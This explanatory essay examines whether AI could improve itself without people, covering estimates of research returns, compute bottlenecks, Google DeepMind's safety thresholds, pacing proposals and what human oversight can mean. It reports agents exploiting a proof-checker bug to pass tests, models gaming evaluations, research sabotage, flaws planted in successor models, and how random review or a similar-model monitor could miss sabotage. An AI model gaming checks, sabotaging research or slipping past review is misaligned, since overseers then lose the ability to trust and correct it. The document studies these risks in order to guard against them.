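Researchers can change how they work, while the formula assumes they keep doing the same steps in the same order. When code is quick to write, a researcher may test five ideas at once instead of one, and the gain is larger than the formula predicts. The gain is smaller than predicted if the researcher then has to review five times as much code.

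### When does progress feed on itself?

Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down, because improvements tend to get harder to find. Economists describe the contest between better researchers and harder problems with a simple model:

growth rate of S = constant × (research effort)^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

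While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice the effort. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

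If β is 1, each doubling of S takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is about 13% less time at r = 1.2 and 15% more at r = 0.8. The table uses an assumed 12 months for the first doubling.

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
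| Tenth | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |

At r = 1.2, software in the model doubles infinitely many times within eight years. That can't happen, so r must fall below 1 at some point, and the practical question is how much software improves before then. At r = 0.8, progress would slow down even if a laboratory removed every person from the process. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out this possibility.

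### What is r?

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system of a given quality fell to one-eighteenth of its earlier level between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1.

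Tadepalli (2026) repeated the calculation with newer data in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. AI models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by that of the second gives r = 1.07. Tadepalli compared this with figures from Eth and Davidson; Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

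| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

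Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates also share a weakness, because they depend on what counts as research effort. Laboratories' computing power grew along with their staff, so some of the progress must have come from running more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental computing each tripled every year. With that growth rate, Tadepalli's efficiency figure gives an r of about 0.84 instead of 1.07, which is below the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion.

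Efficiency is even harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly gains ranging from 1.5-fold for training small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Tadepalli calculated that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. Laboratories probably have the data, since they know how much computing power they used to train each of their models.

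### More copies or better ones?

Tadepalli objects to the simple model's assumption that enough copies of a weak researcher can substitute for a strong one, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much of that work each chip can do. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs fewer chips for the tasks it can already do, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks.

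Tadepalli measured capability with METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. He estimated from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. On that estimate, capability has a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Efficiency barely passes, at 1.07. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held in 49%, and efficiency was the weaker in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain.

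The capability result looks too optimistic. It relies on the assumption that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, but GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. METR's tasks are also mostly ones a computer can score. If AI keeps improving more slowly at work that needs judgement, the last tasks left to people will be harder to automate than their length suggests.

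### Nine per cent, where fifteen are needed

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop already sustains itself, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the next model. For the loop to sustain itself, each point then has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at around 9% a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, so the true figure should be lower still.

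But the 9% is an average, and the gains have probably come faster with recent models. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each point would have brought a 19% gain, above the threshold. If the real gain was only twofold and came in those eight points, the figure would again be 9% per point. The calculation suggests that a self-sustaining loop is unlikely on average since early 2025, but it can't rule one out at the end of that period.

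Any acceleration might also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training that are easy to test, until the parts it can't improve account for most of the cost.

### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Most AI research ideas need testing, and the tests use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models it released. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips would have plenty of ideas but would wait a long time to test them.

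The queue matters less if thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers learn more from each test, and can often try an idea on a small model first. Economists measure this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits progress, however much thinking is done.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies bought far more computing power per employee. On this evidence the elasticity was 2.58, so thinking and computing are good substitutes and a software explosion is plausible.

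Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, allowing that useful experiments may have to grow as models do. Instead of measuring a company's raw computing power, they counted how many near-frontier experiments it could run. Each of these experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

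Neither figure deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, pieced together some of the wages from job advertisements, and had to assume that the ratio of research computing to training computing was always one third at every company. A true ratio of nine, as the OpenAI estimate implies, would not undermine the results if it stayed constant. If the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. The second is especially fragile because its model is about the number of frontier experiments a company could run, and a fixed ratio means that number never changed.

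Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of chips would slow AI down, but they expect better algorithms to let researchers run experiments with less computing power. This works if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test ideas on models near the frontier, the same algorithms also let the laboratory train a larger model, and the next experiment has to match its size. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms brought most of their benefit in very large models, which suggests that testing on small models may not be enough.

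A laboratory could find out more directly by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra chips to others, then comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but consider it expensive. As a cheap alternative, they propose asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the people, twice the chips or both.

Training takes time as well as chips. Suppose a laboratory needs a year to produce a model, and three months of that is the final training run. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the laboratory could produce models at most four times as fast. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms would shorten the training run too. But laboratories would have to use those savings to train faster, and so far they have mostly used them to train bigger models.

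### Seven obstacles

*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, discusses seven obstacles that could slow the move from AGI to superintelligence (ASI). Most of them also apply to AI research before AGI.

| Obstacle | Why it could slow AI | What could overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | High-quality human text runs out | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money and resources | Chips, energy and investment can't keep growing as fast | Income from AI, and greater efficiency |
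| Limits of neural networks | Today's methods may not be enough for AGI | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries come first | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI learns concepts from people and may not form new ones | Learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to score general ability above the human level | AI that helps to write and run tests |
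| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

The paper leaves open which of these will only delay progress and which could stop it. It presents the growing difficulty of research as the least worrying. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, whereas a company could run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours or weeks by reassigning or adding chips. But the extra copies would speed up only the thinking, and they would still have to wait for their experiments.

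Money and public opinion may limit AI self-improvement more than people in AI laboratories think. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The dispute over chips matters because software improvements alone would not need new buildings.

### Results that no machine can check

AI now produces ideas much faster than anyone can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an example from biology. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. When Penadés described the unpublished problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent, it returned five ideas in two days, with the team's answer first. But a biologist who started with that list would still have needed the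 laboratory work to learn that the first idea was right.

Gary Peltz at Stanford used the same agent, Co-Scientist, to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two drugs and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the agent's did. Google DeepMind built Co-Scientist and picked these successes, so we can't tell from them how often it is right. Both cases do show that lab work still takes time, because getting a hypothesis sooner doesn't make cells grow faster.

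AI research is easier to check than biology because the experiments run on computers, but it is still much harder to tell whether a research direction is better than whether a kernel is faster. Without people, the process would lean towards improvements that can be scored automatically, and the models could get steadily better at tests while improving little at anything else.

Automatic checks also fail when agents try hard enough to pass them. *From AGI to ASI* describes an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents picked up the trick and used it on problems they could not solve. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

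This happened even in mathematics, where checking is most reliable. In a closed loop, the damage could build up because a model that had learned to exploit a weak test would help design its successor and possibly the next test. Human reviewers don't catch everything, but they can notice when a score no longer measures what it used to. The agents that objected are a hopeful sign that AI could do some of this reviewing if the system gave them the authority to act.

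### Who picks the problem?

Choosing the right problem matters more when chips are scarce. A researcher with good judgement who has enough chips for only ten experiments may learn as much from them as someone else does from a hundred. If AI had such judgement, it would relieve part of the chip shortage and replace the people who now set research priorities.

There is little evidence on whether AI has good research taste, meaning judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that followed four attempts at autonomous research and found AI weak both in taste and in carrying ideas out. The high ratings are limited evidence because plausible ideas often fail when tried. The best test would be to give AI part of a real laboratory's computing budget for several months and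 compare its results with those of the people who used the rest.

Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians understand them and decide "what questions are worth pursuing next". AI research might come to work the same way. It would be slower than a closed loop, though perhaps not by much, because choosing a direction takes little of a project's time. By Amdahl's law, if people's decisions take 5% of the time now and AI made everything else instant, research could still go 20 times as fast.

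### The abilities Hassabis says are missing

Hassabis has said that today's models still lack several abilities that AGI would need, including continual learning, better memory, reasoning over long periods and forming original hypotheses. Each would also matter to an AI that did research without people.

Continual learning means getting better through experience. A researcher understands a project far better after a year of working on it, but a model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it carries lessons from one task to the next only through notes that it or somebody else has kept. Memory is a related problem, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that searches its old notes may not find the one that matters. Long-horizon reasoning means keeping a plan coherent for months. By METR's measure, the best agents of autumn 2026 could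 complete about half of the tasks that take a person a week, while many research programmes last for years.

Laboratories can get around some of these gaps. *From AGI to ASI* points out that AI can improve through the papers, tools and notes it leaves behind, much as human culture does, without any change to the model itself. A laboratory can then train its next model on that material, which amounts to a slow form of continual learning if it releases a new model every few months. Forgetting makes an individual agent less useful, but a laboratory with many agents and good records may not need each one to remember.

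### The Einstein test

A lack of originality is harder to work around. Hassabis has proposed testing for originality by training an AI only on what people knew up to about 1911, then seeing whether it can discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. The cutoff is needed because a model that has read modern physics can explain the theory even if it couldn't invent anything like it.

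*From AGI to ASI* describes a similar thought experiment with an even earlier cut-off, in which a modern model is trained on as much text as usual but only the science that people knew before Newton. According to the paper, the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to relativity, because AI learns concepts such as force from people who extracted them from the world, and may have no means of forming new ones. Nobody has tested this hypothesis at anything like the scale described.

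Hassabis's version is easier than it sounds. By 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need. The AI would have to connect these ideas and work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time. It could check its answer without a new experiment, because astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory.

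The test is unfair to the AI in other ways. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a model might fail because it had too little to learn from. Later material could also slip in through modern editions and notes, so a success would prove little. One discovery is also a small sample, so a fairer version would use many discoveries from different fields and compare the model's success rate with that of the scientists of the time. Nearly all of them also failed to discover general relativity.

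### What do AI's mathematical results say about originality?

Mathematics in 2026 offered something close to a real Einstein test, because nobody knew the answers. In February, mathematicians set ten research problems they had kept unpublished so that no model could have seen them in training. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six of them within the week allowed. By December, AI had settled famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

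These results show that AI can do more than repeat what is in its training data. A proof that many experts have tried and failed to find must contain something they missed. It may combine known methods in an unusual way, as much of human mathematics does.

These proofs are weaker evidence of the kind of originality Hassabis has in mind. In each case, people had already stated the problem in existing terms, often long ago, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. Einstein had to decide that gravity was the right thing to rethink, then work out what a better theory should look like. The distinction isn't sharp, since a hard proof may need a new concept. A good sign of originality would be mathematicians using ideas from AI's proofs on their own problems.

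Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, so a system can try thousands of approaches and quickly discard the failures. Google DeepMind quotes Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, as expecting "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. An AI researcher with a new idea for training models has no such checker, and may need a week on thousands of chips to learn that the idea doesn't work.

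An AI that fails the Einstein test might still be able to improve itself without people. If Anthropic is right that most AI progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, such an AI could build a better successor without any revolutionary ideas. It would stall only when today's approach stopped producing gains, and then people or a more original AI would have to find a new one.

### When might the loop close?

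At a conference in Berkeley at the start of August, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027 or 2028, according to 鲍 in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注，核心押注"递归自我改进*. The article doesn't give either researcher's reasons.

Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, was less precise at the same event. He described true recursive self-improvement as a model redesigning its whole architecture and developing a new model on its own, and said current technology was far from that. He still expected it, most likely within a few years, because companies already use models to help design parts of other models. He compared this to using steam engines to build the next steam engines. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't support his timeline, because steam engines always needed engineers to design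 them.

Sekhon also called recursive self-improvement the central investment case for the industry's spending on data centres, and admitted that income from AI did not yet justify that spending. Companies that have invested so much in the prospect of self-improvement have a strong incentive to expect it soon.

In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028. METR's pilot study in August 2025 produced much lower numbers for the chance that AI progress, measured by the growth of effective computing power, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Both groups answered before coding agents were in heavy use and before METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled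 its pace, so they might well give higher numbers now.

Cunningham and colleagues cite several recent trends in favour of an early date, such as a 100-fold increase within six months in the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to its own coding agents. They also list reasons to expect a later date: the shortage of chips, the dependence on data and the likelihood that AI will quickly use up the easy improvements. The recent trends support a large speed-up by 2028 more strongly than a closed loop, because they mostly measure coding and experiments, and the work that people still do has changed least.

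Experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether AI research would progress rapidly to a high degree of automation or plateau early. New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps made different assumptions about how AI research works and could each fit the same data into their own view. For example, one camp could see a run of fast releases as the start of explosive progress, while the other could see it as the last of the easy gains.

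The forecasts also concern different events. Clark's is about what an AI could do, but a laboratory whose AI could build its own successor might still choose to keep people in charge. If Google keeps Kavukcuoglu's promise of human oversight, its self-improvement loop will stay open under the strictest definition even after its models can close it.

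## Why does self-improving AI worry Hassabis, and what safeguards exist?

Hassabis told Axios in May that self-improving systems carry risks, but he did not name any. He had said nearly the same thing in January, and he has said a little more since. Other researchers, including some at his own laboratory, have described the dangers in more detail.

### What Hassabis has said

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI without people. Hassabis called the full version "an unknown", according to the World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript. He could "definitely see that working" in coding and mathematics, but thought messier fields might need AGI first and that work involving hardware would go more slowly.

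Hassabis added that "there are also risks to that kind of system" and expected to come back to them. When the moderator later asked about risks, including models that deceive people, he talked about bad actors misusing AI and rival projects racing each other. Neither danger is specific to self-improvement. He thought a race would make it much harder to build safe systems, but called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space".

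By July he thought that condition was not being met. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that people need time and space to get the next step right, and that "we aren't doing that". He also wrote that "robust safeguards" would be needed to keep control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", a need he placed "on the horizon", after the cybersecurity problems that had already arrived.

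Hassabis's most direct warning has the weakest source. In November he talked to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on the podcast *Masters of Scale*. According to a Chinese summary, Sina's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), he worried that self-improvement without human review could move too fast to control and produce intelligence that people struggle to understand. The headline calls recursive self-improvement frightening, but the summary doesn't quote Hassabis directly.

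### Tests take time

Faster development is dangerous if safety testing can't keep up. Suppose a laboratory's tests take two months. If it builds one model a year, it can finish testing each one before the next arrives. But if AI cuts the time between models to a month, the laboratory will have built two newer models by the time it gets the results.

Some safety tests are already a model generation behind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) drew on early results from a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, but the novices had used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind also recruited 610 participants to test whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. More capable AI could not replace these participants, because the researchers wanted to measure people's reactions.

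The best reason to doubt the warnings is that AI can speed up testing too. It can write tests and run thousands of them at once, while the next model still needs chips and a long training run. Google had found no significant acceleration of its research by October, so its testers may have more time than the warnings suggest. But AI helps least with tests that involve people or laboratory work, which cover some of the worst possible harms. Governments also need time to respond, and AI won't necessarily make them faster.

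### Knowing how a model was made

Researchers who choose the training data and write the code themselves can often make a good guess about why a model misbehaves. If agents make thousands of those choices, a lab could end up with a model whose design no employee can explain. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce less material that people can follow and to leave them less time to review it. They note that researchers already struggle to fully understand what AI systems produce.

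That last point can also be an argument against worrying. Nobody fully understood neural networks when people did all the work, so handing work to agents may reduce our understanding only slightly. An agent can record every step it takes, which few busy researchers do. Google DeepMind checked the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro writes out before answering, and found that 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output.

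These figures are encouraging, but they measure whether a person could follow one piece of reasoning. If a laboratory's agents write a million pages a day, it may be that nobody reads them, even if they are perfectly clear. Google DeepMind also warned that models may not always reason in a form that people can follow.

### Flaws that pass to the next model

AI laboratories already use models extensively to filter training data, grade answers and help with safety training. Suppose a model that grades answers tends to reward confident mistakes. Its successor learns to make them, then grades the answers used to train the next model. A flaw can spread this way without any intent.

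A model with aims of its own could also do this deliberately, by planting a weakness in its successor or falsifying an experiment. Google DeepMind includes this danger under "systemic dependence on untrusted systems" in its Gemini 3 Pro report. Outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. The testers thought it unlikely to cause a catastrophe that way on its own.

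A flaw doesn't have to grow, however. Developers train and test each new model afresh, and they have a strong reason to remove flaws that make it less useful. Suppose one training example in 1,000 is bad. If the problem gets 1.5 times worse with each generation, about eight in 1,000 will be bad after five generations. If checks instead halve the problem each generation, about three in 100,000 will be. The outcome depends on whether checks remove flaws faster than models spread them, and nobody has measured that for a closed loop. The most worrying flaws are those that don't hurt performance, because developers are less likely to look for them.

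### A lead that grows

Self-improvement could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead, and better AI lets it work twice as fast for a year while its rival's pace stays the same. The leader makes 24 months of ordinary progress and the rival makes 12, so the gap grows to 15 months. If the two are in different countries, the lead could become a military advantage. Google DeepMind warned that large differences in automation could destabilise relations between states or concentrate economic power.

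Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company's research speeds up enormously in secret, and outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. Governments would then have to respond to systems far more capable than any they had known about.

So far, though, leads in AI have not lasted long. Researchers change jobs, companies copy each other's methods, and a laboratory that is ahead in software still needs chips. Google was behind for much of 2026 and had nearly caught up by October. This is good evidence against a permanent lead under present conditions, but weaker evidence against one in a closed loop, where fewer people would know the methods and be able to take them to a competitor.

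These dangers all grow as people do less of the work. Some experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought AI research tools were fairly mundane, more like a new programming language than the start of an intelligence explosion. But the participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for now.

### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind's main safeguard is its Frontier Safety Framework, which it introduced in May 2024. The framework uses critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Two of these levels concern AI's ability to do AI research. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also has "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. The table combines the 2026 version's rules with the definitions of the two research levels that Google DeepMind used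 for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | It may reach a critical level before the next full assessment | Google assesses how close it is and prepares a response |
| Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | It may be able to significantly undermine human control | Google has to find the risk acceptable before release or high-risk internal use |
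| Acceleration level 1 | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The same, with a safety case and protection against theft of the model |
| Automation level 1 | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same as for acceleration |

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A project can continue after a model reaches a critical level, but the company must add safeguards and judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model or puts it to a high-risk use internally. The rules for misuse, such as helping a hacker, require these safeguards only for external release. The research levels also cover internal use because a model that helps build its successor can be dangerous before any customer can use it.

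But these safeguards are not a condition for "further development", so a laboratory can keep training a model that has reached a critical level if its security against theft is adequate. The company also decides which internal uses count as high-risk. The framework would cover much of what worries people about self-improvement only if the company put agents that train the next model in that category, instead of treating their work as ordinary development.

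A model reaches the acceleration level only after AI progress has already sped up, though the alert threshold is supposed to give earlier notice. The definition Google DeepMind used for Gemini 3 Pro also did not quantify "substantially", so it is unclear whether the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic would count.

### How Google judged its own models

In November 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither research level. It tested the model on five research-engineering tasks from METR's RE-Bench, leaving out two that needed internet access, and gave it 16 two-hour attempts at each task. The model scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the others. Its overall score was still well below the alert threshold.

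Google DeepMind's conclusion that the model can't automate research is convincing, since a model that struggles with tasks lasting several hours can't replace a research team. Google DeepMind also inferred from the same scores that the model couldn't speed up research much, reasoning that it was too far from automating it. This second conclusion is less well supported, because a tool can make people much faster without being able to replace them, which is how Hassabis describes coding agents.

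For Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, Google added the broader assessment that found no significant acceleration of its research. By that finding, Argon had not reached the acceleration level as Google DeepMind defined it for Gemini 3 Pro. It was probably also below the automation level, since people still had to steer or contribute to most code changes. Measuring the pace of research directly is better than inferring it from five tasks. Scores alone are also unreliable because evaluators have caught leading models gaming their tests.

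In both cases, Google was judging its own product. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier warnings that tracked levels provide. It criticises the framework for leaving out who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework says outside experts may take part "as needed", but does not commit to when they would do so or what they would see. The review also calls the tracked level for stealth vague, though arguably the most important to get right.

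Google could fix those problems itself, but it can't make its competitors adopt the same safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. This is one of the main arguments for industry-wide rules.

### A standards body that could slow things down

Hassabis made his most detailed proposal for such rules in a July essay, published by the 14th according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier" and would test them for dangerous abilities and signs of deception.

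At first, laboratories would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Hassabis supports making the tests mandatory once they have proved reliable, and passing them could then become a condition for selling a frontier model in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities.

Tests before release would do little about self-improvement, because a laboratory may already have used the model to build its successor by then. The most relevant part of Hassabis's plan is a single clause suggesting that the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not specify what would make a slowdown necessary or how anyone would enforce it.

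Hassabis wanted the watchdog to start work within months, ideally before the end of the year, and said other laboratory leaders broadly agreed with the idea, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI, publicly endorsed the proposal, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House accord that followed in September relies on auditors that each company hires for itself.

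### Pacing AI that builds AI

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the essay, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request addressed self-improvement more directly than a test before release would. They asked for the ability to control the pace, which a government could want even if it did not yet plan to slow development.

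In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis all backed the call. Hassabis had already said at Davos that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, to give society time to adapt, but that it would require coordination.

Amodei described the main obstacle in the same conversation, saying it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries who were building the same technology at a similar pace. He therefore wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would leave mainly a contest between companies like his and Hassabis's. He was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, he replied that competition from abroad made that impossible. A slowdown that covered only American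 companies would face the same foreign competition.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

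The wait would matter more as AI research got faster. If building a new model took a year, waiting 60 to 90 days would make the process about 16% to 25% longer. If AI cut the building time to four months, the same wait would add 50% to 75%. Even if AI could build a much stronger successor instantly, the wait would limit a laboratory to about four to six generations a year. During each wait, testers could study the new model before it influenced its successor.

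The rule would depend heavily on how the law defines "much stronger". A laboratory could give its own researchers a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the waiting period, that together amount to a large one. To prevent this, the law could compare each model with the last one that completed a full wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor. Inspectors would also need to see which models a laboratory's researchers were using, which may be the best argument for putting evaluators inside the company.

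Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge deserves an answer because Anthropic can afford lawyers and safety teams that a smaller competitor may not have. Mandatory assessments and resident evaluators would be a heavier expense for a new laboratory trying to reach the frontier. The wait is harder to explain as capture, since it would hold back whichever laboratory had the strongest model, often Anthropic. The wait could still protect the leaders as a group if they all slowed down together. Having an independent regulator set the thresholds would reduce the risk of capture. Hassabis's proposal has a similar weakness, because the industry would provide most of the money and help design the first tests.

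### What does human oversight mean?

Faisal reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu has promised Google will never fully give up human oversight of self-improvement. According to Sina, Hassabis also wanted people to remain able to correct and stop AI systems when he spoke on the November podcast.

A company could keep such a promise in very different ways. People might approve every change an agent makes, check a sample of the changes, or read a weekly summary. They might also do none of this and just keep the power to shut the system down, which helps only if someone notices a reason to use it.

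Google's promise is easy to keep for now, because agents probably make only about 12% of its code changes alone. If that share rose to 90%, people could no longer review everything without giving up much of the speed they had gained. They could check a random sample instead, which would probably catch a common fault but could easily miss a single act of sabotage. Suppose agents made 1,000 changes and people carefully checked 100 at random. If 20 changes were harmful, the reviewers would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one, but if only one was harmful, they would have a 10% chance of finding it.

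A laboratory can improve its chances by choosing what to review. People could check every change to the next model's training data, the system that grades its answers and the software that monitors the agents. They could leave most of the less important changes, such as those to the appearance of an internal web page, to automatic tests. Google lists monitoring of its AI among Argon's safeguards, and that monitoring could also help people decide where to look. But if the monitor is a similar model, it may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches.

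People could also reserve certain decisions for themselves, such as whether to start a large training run or give agents more access. There are few such decisions, so this would take little time, and it is the kind of oversight that competing developers are most likely to keep. It would also be the easiest to reduce to a formality. A manager who approves a training run based on a report that AI wrote, about experiments that AI designed and checked, oversees the process in name but has little independent evidence.

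Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if the companies don't want to lose oversight. Google could make its promise harder to erode by publishing which decisions only people may make, how much of the agents' work people check, and how often those checks find serious problems.
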